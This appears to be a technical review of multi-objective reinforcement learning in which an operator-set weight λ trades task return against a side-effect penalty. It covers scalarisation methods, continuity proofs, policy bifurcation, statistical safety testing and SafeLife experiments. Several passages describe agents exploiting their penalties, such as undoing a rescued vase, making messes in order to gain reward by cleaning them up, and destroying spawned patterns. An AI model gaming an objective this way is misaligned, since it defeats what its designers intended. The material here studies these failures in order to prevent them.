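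The hopper experiments compared temperatures of 0.02, 0.07, 0.2 and 0.8. Higher temperatures made learning faster and more stable, but final performance fell at 0.8. The study did not measure how abruptly each robot's behaviour changed with the weights. CAPQL's cone of weights also extended only 22.5 degrees from equal weights. With two objectives, this means λ between about 0.41 and 2.41, which would exclude the vase robot's breakpoint at 3.5.

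CAPQL's scores depend heavily on its network as well as its objective. *Momba* (Štafa, Heiskanen and colleagues, 2026) kept the entropy-regularised objective but used a more modern network and predicted the distribution of returns instead of only their average. These changes substantially improved hypervolume and expected utility across seven simulated control tasks.

As Ambadkar and colleagues note, CAPQL still optimises a weighted sum. λ therefore still sets how much return the agent will give up to avoid one unit of impact, although the agent now also gives up return for randomness.

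### The smooth Tchebycheff utility

A curved function of the returns can select intermediate averages without any reward for randomness. The weighted Tchebycheff method starts from an ideal outcome, which for the vase robot is a return of 10 with no impact, though no plan achieves this. The method multiplies each objective's shortfall from the ideal by its weight and minimizes the largest result.

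The smooth version takes the other shortfalls into account too. It maximises

u(f, w) = −τ log Σₖ exp(wₖ(Iₖ − fₖ)/τ),

where f is the vector of expected returns, I is the ideal outcome and τ controls the smoothing. As τ approaches 0, only the largest weighted shortfall matters. Qiu and colleagues recommend Tchebycheff methods over weighted sums because the weights give better control over which Pareto-optimal policy the agent learns.

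With τ = 0.5 and weights (1/(1+λ), λ/(1+λ)), the vase robot's expected impact compares with the other objectives as follows:

| λ | Weighted sum | Weighted sum with entropy, T = 0.5 | Smooth Tchebycheff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 2 to 8 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |

The Tchebycheff robot also chooses between the two plans at random. At λ = 0.5 it breaks the vase in a third of its runs, because mixing the plans balances its average return and average impact better than either plan does alone.

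With the Tchebycheff objective, λ no longer sets how much return the robot gives up to avoid each unit of impact. At every λ from 0.2 to 1, the robot gives up 0.5 units of return per unit of impact avoided. It mixes the same two plans throughout this range, and λ only sets how often it uses each one. At λ = 5, a robot with a weighted sum would stand still, but the Tchebycheff robot takes the detour in about half of its runs, because standing still would leave its return far below the ideal. An operator used to weighted sums would be surprised that it isn't more cautious.

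The result also depends on the ideal outcome, which the developer must choose or estimate. If the developer set the ideal return at 20 instead of 10, the robot would break the vase in every run at λ = 0.5.

### One return vector for each weight

Kubo and colleagues prove that, under the smooth Tchebycheff utility, each vector of positive weights has exactly one best return vector. This return vector is Pareto-optimal, and every Pareto-optimal return vector is best for some weights. If every weight is at least some positive number δ, the best return vector is Lipschitz continuous in the weights.

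Maximising u is the same as minimising Σₖ exp(wₖ(Iₖ − fₖ)/τ), which is strictly convex when all weights are positive. If two different return vectors tied for the minimum, the point halfway between them would have a lower value. A randomised policy can achieve that halfway point, so no tie is possible. A weighted sum is linear, so all the points on a flat edge can tie.

Curvature also limits how far the optimum moves when the weights change. The curvature for each objective contains the factor (wₖ/τ)², which vanishes as wₖ approaches zero, so the proof requires weights of at least δ. With two objectives and δ = 0.1, the theorem covers λ from about 0.11 to 9.

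The Lipschitz constant in the proof can be very large. With returns from 0 to 1, an ideal of 1.1 on each objective and δ = 0.1, the constant is about 1,400 for τ = 0.5 and 6.5 million for τ = 0.1. Even the smaller constant would allow the returns to cross their whole range when the weights change by about 0.001. The actual change can be much gentler, although the theorem alone doesn't guarantee this. For example, the vase robot's expected impact falls by only about 0.11 between λ = 0.49 and λ = 0.51.

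The theorem is about returns, so it does not determine whether the robot should toss a coin between two plans or follow a single third plan when both options have the same average returns.

Kubo and colleagues developed an algorithm, CMDPI, to find the best returns. In each round, it gives more temporary weight to objectives with large weighted shortfalls, then improves the policy for those temporary weights while penalising departures from the previous policy. When the vase robot mixes its two plans, the temporary weights settle at values where both plans score equally, and the penalty keeps the policy from switching entirely to one of them. If the starting policy is continuous in the operator's weights and gives every action some probability, the policy itself remains continuous in those weights after any finite number of exact updates. Kubo and colleagues leave open whether this also holds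 in the limit.

### Tests of the smooth Tchebycheff method

Kubo and colleagues first compared three objectives, using 100 evenly spaced weight vectors, on a problem with four states and two actions, where they could calculate everything exactly. The weighted sum produced only corners of the front. CAPQL also produced intermediate outcomes, but at the temperatures that filled the gaps well, many of its outcomes moved away from the true front. CMDPI's outcomes stayed on the front and covered it more evenly at all three values of τ they tried.

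They then trained networks on eight standard discrete-action tasks, with eight runs per task. Among six methods, CMDPI had the best average rank on hypervolume, 1.75, compared with 4.12 for CAPQL and 4.25 for a plain weighted sum. Its lead on expected utility was well within the uncertainty, with an average rank of 3.12 compared with 3.38 for the next best method. Expected utility averages weighted sums, so it favours methods trained on weighted sums.

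The results also varied by task. CMDPI did better than the weighted sum in a mining-cart task, with a hypervolume of 65 compared with zero, but worse in a lunar-landing task, with an expected utility of −8.6 compared with 12.1.

For continuous actions, Kubo and colleagues found the full method hard to implement stably, so they used a simpler version, PCSAC, without the penalty for departing from the previous policy. Among methods that learned a model of the environment, PCSAC had the best average rank, 1.25 on both hypervolume and expected utility, compared with 1.75 for CAPQL. Among methods without such a model, it tied for first on hypervolume and was a close second on expected utility.

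These tests do not show that the networks' behaviour changed gradually with the weight, because hypervolume and expected utility do not measure that. The theorem does not cover the networks either. Training sometimes sampled weights close to zero, where the continuity guarantee breaks down. The developers also had to estimate the ideal outcome from observed rewards, although multiplying their estimate by factors from 0.1 to 5 caused no consistent loss of performance. A network can smooth out a jump that remains in the objective, so even a smooth curve would not show that the objective made it smooth.

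Curved objectives are also harder to learn from samples. Applying a curved function to a noisy estimate of the returns introduces a systematic error, which does not happen with a weighted sum. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy's parameters directly, can overcome this error and reach the same accuracy as standard reinforcement learning with roughly as much data.

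### Applying the utility to single episodes

The continuity theorem applies the utility to expected returns, so a robot can satisfy it by breaking the vase in only some runs. A developer who cares about each run can instead apply the utility to every episode's returns and maximise the average. Peng, Tian and Fain study this objective, known as expected scalarised return, in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*. The agent must track the rewards it has accumulated, because they affect which action is best next.

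Mixing plans no longer helps, because the average utility of a mixture cannot exceed that of its best plan. The robot's behavior therefore changes abruptly again, but the jumps can be smaller. Suppose the robot can also squeeze past the vase (return 8, impact 5). With the original Tchebycheff method, it goes through the vase when λ is below 0.25, squeezes past it up to 0.6, takes the detour up to 5, and then stands still. Its largest drop in impact is 3 instead of 6. If it could not squeeze past, its impact would again fall from 8 to 2 in a single jump, at λ = 0.375.

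## How a smooth response can hide an abrupt change

Suppose a developer measures the vase robot's average impact at several penalty weights and finds that it falls gradually from 8 to 2, passing through 5 at λ = 0.5. Five different situations could produce this result.

| Why the chart looks smooth | Single runs at λ = 0.5 | Do repeats from one start differ? | Do starts differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
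| The best plan changes gradually | Every run has an impact of 5 | No | No |
| The robot picks one of two plans at random | Half of the runs have an impact of 8, half have 2 | Yes | No |
| Each room has its own breakpoint | Always 8 in half of the rooms, always 2 in the rest | No | Yes |
| The network blurs two plans together | Every run takes a route between the two plans, with an impact of 5 | No | No |
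| The grid steps over a jump | Nobody measured λ = 0.5, and the chart joins 8 at λ = 0.4 to 2 at λ = 0.6 | Unknown | Unknown |

Sometimes the optimum does change gradually, as it did for the robot that slowed down one setting at a time to avoid scuffing the floor. A small change in λ then slightly changes every run. In the other four situations, an operator who relies on the chart can be badly wrong about what the next run will do.

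### Averages over different behaviours

A robot trained with an entropy bonus picks its plan at random, with probabilities that change gradually with λ. A histogram of its impacts at λ = 0.5 has one peak at 8, another at 2 and nothing at the average. Percentiles show this split over a whole sweep of λ. The median jumps from 8 to 2 when the share of runs through the vase falls below half, and the 99th percentile does the same when that share falls below 1%. For the earlier robot with a temperature of 0.5, the 99th percentile drops at about λ = 0.88, where the average impact is already down to 2.06.

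The histogram also has two peaks if the robot behaves consistently in each room but the rooms have different breakpoints, as in the earlier example with 100 rooms. The developer can tell the two cases apart by repeating runs from the same starting state. If the repeats differ, the robot is choosing at random. If they agree, its behavior depends on the room, and the developer can find out which rooms are dangerous at λ = 0.5 and set a higher weight in those rooms.

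Swazinna and colleagues ran a small test of LION that probably combined a switch of this kind with a gradual change. The logged controller moved an agent on a plane to the nearer of two points, one at the lower left and one at the upper right. The highest rewards were closer to the lower-left point. As the policy gained freedom to depart from the controller, it increasingly headed for the lower left instead of the upper right. During this stage, an average over starting positions could drift steadily while individual agents switched from one destination to the other. With still more freedom, the lower-left destination itself moved slowly towards the centre of the rewards.

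Researchers usually average over several training runs as well. If 12 networks each drop from 8 to 2 at a different λ between 0.45 and 0.55, the average falls in 12 steps of 0.5 and looks nearly smooth. The operator will use only one of those networks, so the developer should plot each network separately.

### Actions between two plans

Now suppose the robot can pass the vase on either side, steering with a number from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Passing on the left is quicker but disturbs a rug, so it has a return of 8 and an impact of 2. Passing on the right has a return of 7 and an impact of 1. The two plans tie at λ = 1, so the best steering value jumps from −1 to +1 as λ rises past 1. Steering between −0.5 and 0.5 drives the robot into the vase, which ends the run with a return of 0 and an impact of 8.

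Standard neural networks are continuous functions of their inputs, so a deterministic network that steers at −1 for one penalty weight and at +1 for another must steer at 0 for some weight in between. Steering at 0 drives the agent into the vase, which scores −8 at λ = 1, while passing on either side scores 6.

The width of this band of weights depends on how steeply the network's output can change with λ. If the steering changes by at most 20 per unit of λ, it needs an interval at least 0.1 wide to go from −1 to +1, and the band where the robot hits the vase is at least 0.05 wide. A network ten times as steep can narrow the band to a tenth of that width but cannot remove it. For a network with continuous actions, a smoothness term like the mood-conditioned agent's would tend to widen the band.

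The band's width in λ also depends on how the input is scaled. If the network receives the penalty's share of the weight vector and its steering changes by at most 20 per unit of that share, a band centred on the breakpoint at λ = 1 runs from about 0.82 to 1.22. Around a breakpoint at λ = 9, it would run from about 5.7 to 19.

A developer who tested λ = 0.8 and λ = 1.25 would measure impacts of 2 and 1. An exactly optimal agent would also have an impact of at most 2 at every weight in between. This network reaches an impact of 8 in that range because its behavior cannot change abruptly as λ changes.

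The argument applies to deterministic policies with continuous actions, such as LION's. A policy that assigns probabilities to separate moves can shift probability from "left" to "right" without choosing the middle. A policy that draws its steering from a single bell curve still has the problem, because the centre of the curve has to pass through 0 as it moves from left to right.

A robot heading for the vase might still correct its course later, but *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) proves that such corrections cannot always keep a continuous policy safe. In the paper's main example, a car approaches an obstacle in the middle of the road and should pass it on whichever side the car starts.

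Suppose a car starts at every position across the road, and all the cars follow the same policy. If the policy and the cars' dynamics are continuous, cars that start close together stay close together, so the cars always form an unbroken line. If one end of the line passes to the left of the obstacle, the other passes to the right, and every car reaches the far side, at least one car must go through the obstacle.

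A continuous policy can avoid this by always passing on the same side, though it loses some reward. But Zou and colleagues prove that no continuous policy can bring every car safely to the goal if the possible starting positions surround the obstacle and the goal is an area with no obstacle inside it.

The theorems concern changes in the starting state, but λ can be treated as an extra state variable that stays constant during the run. Robots that start from the same place, one for each λ from 0.8 to 1.25, therefore also form an unbroken line as they move. If the robots at the two ends of the line pass the vase on different sides, and all the robots end up beyond it, some of them must hit it.

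In Zou and colleagues' simulations, the continuous policies steered around the obstacle from most starting positions but drove at it from a band of positions less than a centimetre across. A standard evaluation with a limited number of random starts had missed this, so one of the continuous policies had appeared safe. On a road 4 metres wide, a random start has a 0.25% chance of falling in a 1-centimetre band, so 100 random starts would all miss the band 78% of the time. In a test with a real wheeled robot, the continuous policy avoided the obstacle when starting from the sides but hit it when starting from the centre.

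To fix this, they use a network that proposes several candidate actions with a probability for each, then takes the most probable one. The steering can then jump from one candidate to another, which is safer in a case like this because a gradual change causes the accident. They also limit how steeply each candidate can change, so that the network learns two separate actions instead of one steep curve between them. With this policy, the real robot avoided the obstacle from every starting position they tried.

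### Jumps that come from training noise

Comparing separately trained policies can lead to the opposite mistake of seeing a jump where the best behaviour has none. Two policies trained at the same weight usually differ somewhat because they start with different random parameters and collect different experience. So if two specialist policies, one trained at λ = 0.6 and the other at λ = 0.7, behave differently, the weight may not be the reason.

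The large action jumps between neighbouring specialists in the mood experiments are hard to interpret because, as Fumarola and Ruan note, switching to another specialist can also change unrelated habits. For example, one robot might circle an empty table clockwise and another anticlockwise, with no difference in impact. Fumarola and Ruan did not report how much two specialists trained for the same mood differ.

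Small training errors matter most when the best plans are nearly tied. Xu shows that a slight change in the reward cannot make a clearly inferior action optimal, so small training errors probably do little harm when one plan is well ahead. At λ = 0.49, the original vase robot's two best plans are almost tied, and two specialists trained at that weight could easily choose different ones. At λ = 0.3, going through the vase leads by 1.2, so two specialists trained there should both choose it if training went reasonably well.

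To check a suspected breakpoint at λ = 0.5, a developer can train three specialists at λ = 0.3 and three at λ = 0.7, then see whether the three boldest policies all come from the lower weight. If the weight made no difference, any three of the six would be equally likely to be the boldest. There are 20 such sets, so this result would have a probability of 1 in 20. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) describes the general principle that if two samples come from the same distribution, every reordering of the pooled results is equally likely. With four specialists at each weight, the probability falls to 1 in 70. With one at each, it is 1 in 2, so the result would be almost no evidence that the weight matters.

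This test shows only that the weight matters. To learn whether the change is abrupt, the developer also needs specialists at weights such as 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. If the best plan changes gradually, these specialists should have intermediate impacts. If it changes abruptly, each should have an impact close to 8 or 2, though near the breakpoint some may be close to 8 and others close to 2. If every specialist has an impact of 8 or 2 but every run of the conditioned network at λ = 0.5 has an impact of 5, the network is probably blending the two plans.

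### Searching for a transition

Training specialists takes a lot of compute, so it helps to know first where a transition might be. The search that takes the least compute runs no episodes. The developer stores a fixed set of states, feeds them to the network at neighbouring penalty weights and compares the resulting actions. For 1,000 states and 1,001 penalty weights, this takes about a million network evaluations.

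Fumarola and Ruan measured their agent's sensitivity to mood on a shared set of observations. Otherwise, a bold agent and a cautious agent would visit different places, and the comparison would mix differences in behaviour with differences in location. They also suggest measuring how much the agent's actions differ between neighbouring moods before deployment.

An average over states can hide an important change. Li and colleagues proved that neighbouring policies on the Pareto front usually differ in only one state. If the robot's choice reverses completely at the fork leading to the vase but stays the same in the other 999 stored states, the average difference is only 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer should therefore also check the largest differences, and make sure the stored states include forks and places the robot reaches at both low and high weights.

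The developer still needs to run episodes, because a slight difference in steering can decide whether the robot clears the vase or clips it. A coarse grid of λ values is a reasonable start. If the impact is 8 at λ = 0.4 and 2 at λ = 0.6, the developer can test λ = 0.5 and then keep halving the interval with the larger drop. Each half will contain about half of the drop if the impact falls steadily, but one half will contain all of it if the impact falls in a single jump. After five halvings the interval is about 0.006 wide. If it still contains the whole drop of 6 and the operator's control moves in steps of 0.01, the operator will experience a jump even if the curve is smooth at a finer scale.

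This search can fail when the settings at both ends look safe. The robot that steers into the vase near λ = 1 has low impact on both sides of the dangerous band. If the band is 0.05 wide and the grid points are 0.5 apart, there is only a 1 in 10 chance that a grid point lands inside it. The actions still reveal the problem, because the robot steers left at one setting and right at the next. The developer should therefore refine the grid wherever the actions or the impact change fastest.

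### How many episodes a test needs

Detecting rare accidents takes far more episodes than detecting a shift in the average. Suppose the developer wants to show that at λ = 1 the robot breaks the vase in fewer than 1% of episodes. If the true rate were 1%, the probability of n episodes without an accident would be 0.99ⁿ. This first falls below 5% at n = 299, so 299 episodes without an accident rule out a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence.

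*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) turns this reasoning into a general method for choosing the settings of a trained model. For each candidate setting, the method assumes the setting is unsafe and computes a p-value, the probability of getting results at least this good under that assumption. If the p-value is small enough, the method rejects the assumption and the setting passes. For a clean record and a limit of 1%, the p-value is 0.99ⁿ.

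Testing many weights makes it more likely that an unsafe one will pass by luck. If the developer tests 20 weights with 299 episodes each, and all of them have an accident rate of 1%, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error by the number of tests, which leaves 0.25% for each weight. Each weight must then complete 597 episodes without an accident to pass.

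| Accident rate to rule out | Weights tested | Clean episodes per weight | Total episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 299 | 299 |
| 1% | 20 | 597 | 11,940 |
| 1% | 100 | 757 | 75,700 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 2,995 | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 5,989 | 119,780 |

Defining an accident as a yes-or-no event reduces the number of episodes needed. Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to any score between 0 and 1, would require 14,979 clean episodes to rule out an accident rate of 1% at a single weight. Farzaneh and Simeone recommend exact binomial probabilities for yes-or-no outcomes because using them identifies more of the safe settings.

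Even a safe robot can fail a test that allows no accidents. A robot with a true accident rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, would complete 299 episodes without an accident only 74% of the time. A test that allows one accident needs 473 episodes. The developer has to choose between the two tests in advance, because running 299 episodes and extending the test to 473 after a single accident would raise the chance of passing a robot with a 1% accident rate from 5% to about 7.6%.

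Farzaneh and Simeone describe another test, based on e-values, that lets the developer check the results after every episode and stop at any time. The developer keeps a score that starts at 1, rises with each clean episode and falls with each accident. If the true accident rate is 1% or more, the score does not rise on average, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, the passing score. In one version, a clean episode raises the score by about 0.5% and an accident halves it. A robot with no accidents passes after 595 episodes, and each accident adds about 138 episodes.

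These calculations assume that the episodes are independent examples of the conditions the robot will face. Fumarola and Ruan used 512 episodes for each mood and training run. That many independent episodes without an accident would rule out an accident rate above about 0.6%. However, the Pac-Man world had only 64 test mazes. If some mazes reliably trap the agent, the relevant sample size is the number of different mazes, and 64 mazes without an accident would only rule out failure in more than about 4.6% of mazes.

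### Selecting settings that pass

Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe fixed sequence testing, which avoids the Bonferroni correction. The developer chooses an order before seeing the results, such as from the highest λ to the lowest, tests each weight at the full 5% error level, and stops at the first weight that fails. The procedure can approve an unsafe weight only if the first unsafe weight in the order passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Approving twenty weights then takes 299 clean episodes each, or 5,980 in total, instead of 11,940.

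This saving is less useful if safe weights often fail the test by chance. A robot with an accident rate of 0.1% at every weight would pass only about three weights on average before the sequence stopped. If the test instead ran 1,000 episodes per weight and allowed up to four accidents, the robot would have about a 93% chance of passing all 20 weights, but testing them all would take 20,000 episodes.

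The procedure resembles a method that Armstrong and Levinstein distrusted, lowering λ until the agent does something useful. It adds a rule for how much evidence to collect before each step. The tests still expose the environment to the first unsafe weight, so they should be run in a simulator or a room without valuable vases.

Fixed sequence testing does not assume that lower weights are more dangerous, but the order of testing affects how many weights pass the test. If the robot that can pass on either side fails at λ = 1, testing stops before reaching λ = 0.8, which is safe. Angelopoulos and colleagues allow several starting points and divide the error allowance between them. With two starting points, each weight needs 368 clean episodes to pass the test.

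After the tests, the operator may use any weight that passed, including the one with the highest return in the test data. The 95% confidence applies to all the passing weights together, so choosing among them afterwards does not weaken it.

When an agent has several settings, their combinations have no obvious order from cautious to bold. The mood-conditioned agent has three settings, and 20 values of each would give 8,000 combinations. With a Bonferroni correction, each combination would need 1,193 clean episodes, or about 9.5 million in total.

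For such cases, Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, divide the data into two parts. They use the first part to find the combinations on the Pareto front and rank them from most to least likely to be safe. They then test the combinations in that order on the second part and stop at the first failure. The tests must use new data because a combination can reach the top of the ranking by luck.

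The experiments applied Pareto Testing to BERT, a language model, with 6,480 combinations of three settings that save computation by skipping parts of the network. The aim was to save as much computation as possible while keeping the loss of accuracy below a limit. On all five text-classification tasks, Pareto Testing used the least computation among the methods that guarantee control of this loss. Without a correction for testing many combinations, the selected settings exceeded the limit in more than the permitted 10% of trials. The experiments did not involve agents, but Farzaneh and Simeone's version of the framework includes policies that output sequences of actions.

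### Weights between the tested ones

Passing the test at one weight doesn't guarantee passing at nearby weights. The robot may pass at λ = 0.8 and λ = 1.25 and still steer into the vase at λ = 1. Learn then Test works with a finite list of settings, and Farzaneh and Simeone describe extending it to continuous ranges as an open problem. They also warn that the guarantees may fail if conditions during use differ from those in the tests, as they would in a new kind of house.

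Drawing conclusions about untested weights requires a further assumption. If the accident rate never rises with λ, an agent that passes at λ = 1 will also pass at every higher weight. For an exactly optimal agent, the expected total penalty never rises with λ, but the frequency of a particular accident can. For the network that blurs left and right, both rise over some range of λ.

A limit on how fast the accident rate can change with λ would also help. If the rate changes by at most 0.1 per unit of λ and the developer tests weights 0.05 apart, an accident rate of at most 1% at the tested weights implies at most 1.25% between them. But no such limit holds at the original vase robot's breakpoint, where the operator most needs one, because the accident rate drops from 100% to 0 at that single weight.

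A limit on how fast the actions change is easier to enforce in a continuous network. If the steering changes by at most 20 per unit of λ and the tested weights are 0.01 apart, then at any weight in between, the steering is within 0.1 of its value at the nearest tested weight in the same state. If the robot still clears the vase in tests where its steering is off by up to 0.1 at every step, the gaps between tested weights should be safe too. Zou and colleagues limit each candidate action in this way, but their policy can still jump from one candidate to another, and the limit would not cover a gap where that happens.

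Testers can also draw a new λ for each episode from the range the operator expects to use. Then 299 episodes without an accident show, with 95% confidence, that the accident rate averaged over that range is below 1%. The robot could still break the vase every time λ falls in a band that covers just under 1% of the draws, and an operator who left the control in that band would have an accident in every run.

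The operator can also use only weights that have passed testing. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues prove that any random mixture of approved settings meets the same limits, so an intermediate level of caution is still available. If λ = 0.8 and λ = 1.25 have both passed, the robot can toss a coin to choose between them before each run and keep its overall accident rate within the limit. A fixed weight of λ = 1 would need its own test.

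## Side-effect penalties as the adjustable objective

So far, the vase robot's impact has been a given number, such as 8 for going through the vase. A real robot would have to calculate its impact at every step, including damage that nobody listed in advance. This makes a weight on impact harder to interpret than a weight on energy use or collisions, which the robot can measure directly.

No published agent appears to take the weight of a general impact measure as an input, although the idea fits existing methods. A reader commenting on Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert's *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* likes multi-objective reinforcement learning partly because a person can change how the objectives combine while the agent runs. To build an agent with an adjustable impact penalty, a developer would have to compute the penalty as a separate reward channel,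 choose a baseline for it, fix its scale, and train the network over a range of λ.

### The penalty channel and its baseline

As with any other objective, the algorithm records the penalty separately from the task reward. The penalty measures how far the current state is from a baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines:

| Baseline | State used for comparison | Possible problem |
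|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was at the start | The robot prevents changes that would have happened anyway |
| Inaction | The world as it would be if the robot had done nothing since the start | The robot undoes its own task after collecting the reward |
| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if the robot had done nothing instead of its last action | The penalty misses delayed damage |

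In their example of the starting-state problem, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the robot takes it off the belt to keep the world as it was. In their example of the inaction problem, the robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would break it. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so the robot puts it back on the belt after collecting the reward.

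The stepwise baseline removes both incentives, but on its own it misses delayed damage. If the robot puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. The algorithm can detect this damage by simulating inaction from both the current state and the baseline state and comparing the results.

Inaction can also be dangerous. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that a car whose driver does nothing on a motorway will probably crash. They also discuss a robot that leaves the front door open when it goes shopping, and the wind knocks over a vase. With the stepwise baseline and simulated inaction, the robot incurs the penalty when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards, so it has no reason to close it.

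The baseline also matters if the operator changes λ during an episode. Some penalties subtract λ from the robot's reward when it makes a change and add λ back if it reverses the change. If λ rises from 0.1 to 1 in between, the robot loses 0.1 for making a mess and gains 1 for cleaning it up. A network trained with a changing λ could learn to make messes so that it can clean them up later. To prevent this, the developer can subtract the extra 0.9 for each unreversed change when λ rises. The stepwise baseline adds nothing back for reversing a change, so raising λ gives the robot no reason to repair earlier damage.

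### What the algorithm must compute, and whether it depends on λ

For relative reachability, the algorithm needs R(x; y), which measures how easily the robot can get from state x to state y, for every pair of states. The penalty in state s, with baseline s′ and n possible states, is

(1/n) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0),

where the sum covers every state y. A room with ten positions for the robot and ten vases, each whole or broken, has 10,240 states and therefore about 105 million pairs. This is feasible for small grid worlds but not for a house.

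Attainable utility preservation replaces the states with a chosen set of auxiliary goals. For each goal i, the algorithm needs Qᵢ(s, a), the return the robot could get on that goal after taking action a, and Qᵢ(s, ∅), the return it could get after doing nothing for one step. The penalty is

Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Because gains in ability count as well as losses, the robot can even incur a penalty for repairing something it broke earlier.

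Neither formula contains λ. Reachability depends on how the environment works, and each Qᵢ assumes a robot that pursues only goal i. A developer can therefore compute these quantities once and use them for every λ. An off-policy algorithm can also rescore a stored step at a new λ without recomputing its penalty. The total future penalty still depends on λ, as with any other objective.

The independence from λ is easy to lose if the developer learns the auxiliary values from the conditioned agent's own experience. A cautious agent will supply little data about broken vases, so the penalty for breaking one may be wrong. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli avoid this problem in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) by learning the auxiliary values before they train the main agent.

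Lindner and colleagues suggest another change that would make the penalty depend on λ. They object that under simulated inaction a robot can jump but can't plan its landing, and they propose simulating the agent's current policy instead. In a weight-conditioned agent, that policy depends on λ, so the same jump could have different penalties at different values of λ. The best score would then no longer be a maximum of linear functions of λ, and the proof that the optimal penalty never rises with λ would fail.

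### Keeping the meaning of λ across tasks

Under relative reachability, what an operator learns about λ = 1 in one room may not hold in the next, even when the penalty's units stay the same. In the room with ten vases, the first vase is whole in half of all states. Ignoring travel time, breaking it makes those states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking a second vase adds only 0.25, a third adds 0.125, and breaking all ten gives a total penalty of 0.999.

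Suppose each broken vase saves enough time to add 0.2 to the robot's return. In a room with one vase, the robot avoids breaking it whenever λ is above 0.4. In the room with ten, breaking them all adds 2 to the return and just under 1 to the penalty, so the robot switches directly from breaking all ten to breaking none when λ rises past about 2. At λ = 1, it therefore leaves the single vase intact but breaks all ten in the other room.

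Turner and colleagues' scaling of attainable utility preservation has a different weakness. It divides the penalty by the total ability the robot would have if it did nothing. This cancels the units, but the total varies from state to state, so the penalty for losing one unit of ability is 0.1 when the robot has ten units and 0.5 when it has two. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) leaves out the division because its method keeps adjusting λ anyway.

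If a person sets λ, the developer could instead divide the side-effect penalty by the penalty for a familiar event, such as breaking one vase. Then λ would be the return the robot should give up to avoid that event. This helps with units but not with the shrinking penalties in relative reachability, where ten broken vases would count as about two.

### Training over a range of λ

After choosing the penalty, the developer can train the network on randomly drawn weights, as for any other objective. High weights are a problem early in training, when the robot has not yet learned to earn the task reward. Moving then brings penalties and little reward, so the robot may learn to stand still.

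Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli trained ordinary agents, raising λ steadily from 0.001 to a final weight fixed for each agent, 0.1 by default. They warn that if λ gets too large, the agent has no time to adapt its behaviour and avoids the penalty by doing nothing. For a conditioned network, the developer could start with a narrow range of low weights and extend it upwards, while still sampling low weights so that the network keeps its bolder behaviour. Because the early weights are all low, the agent would be most destructive early in training, so that stage should be done in a simulator.

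### SafeLife: less measured change, more damage

The best evidence on how an impact weight affects behaviour comes from agents trained separately for each λ. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a grid world based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent must create patterns in marked places or remove red patterns. Nearby green patterns are fragile and irrelevant to the task. Some levels contain spawners, which keep producing random yellow patterns.

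For their simple penalty, they used the starting-state baseline. The agent loses λ for each cell that changes from its starting state and gets λ back if it restores the cell. They measured side effects differently, by comparing the board after the episode with a board that no agent had touched. These are the results for the removal task, averaged over 100 levels played ten times each:

| Level type | λ | Task performance | Damage to green patterns | Damage to yellow patterns |
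|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | – |
| Static | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.21 | – |
| Static | 1 | 0.70 | 0.19 | – |
| Static | 1.5 | 0.49 | 0.12 | – |
| Static | 2 | 0.53 | 0.10 | – |
| With spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| With spawners | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| With spawners | 1 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| With spawners | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

On static levels, the penalty worked moderately well. Raising λ from 0 to 1 reduced damage to the green patterns by about 30% with little loss of performance. On the harder task of creating patterns, raising λ from 0 to 2 reduced the damage from 0.35 to 0.13, but performance fell from 0.48 to 0.27.

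With spawners, raising λ from 0 to 0.5 increased damage to the yellow patterns about tenfold. A score of about 0.1 arises by chance even if the agent leaves the patterns alone, so the agent with no penalty did them essentially no harm. The agent with λ = 0.5 destroyed new yellow cells because they made the board differ from its starting state, which is the sushi problem on a larger scale.

A conditioned network trained on this penalty would probably learn the same behaviour, so adjusting λ in either direction would mislead an operator. Raising λ from 0 to be careful would cause more damage. Lowering it from 1.5, where the agent does almost nothing, to 1 would cause heavy damage with only modest task performance. The theorem that the optimal penalty never rises with λ does not rule this out, because it covers changes from the starting state and not the damage that people care about.

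Agents trained with the penalty also did not reliably learn which patterns to avoid. In a navigation task, the agent could reach the exit through fragile green patterns or through yellow ones that soon recover. It reached the exit in 64% of episodes with λ = 0 and in 3.4% with λ = 0.2. Damage to the green patterns was higher with the penalty (0.75 compared with 0.62), although the scores varied widely between episodes.

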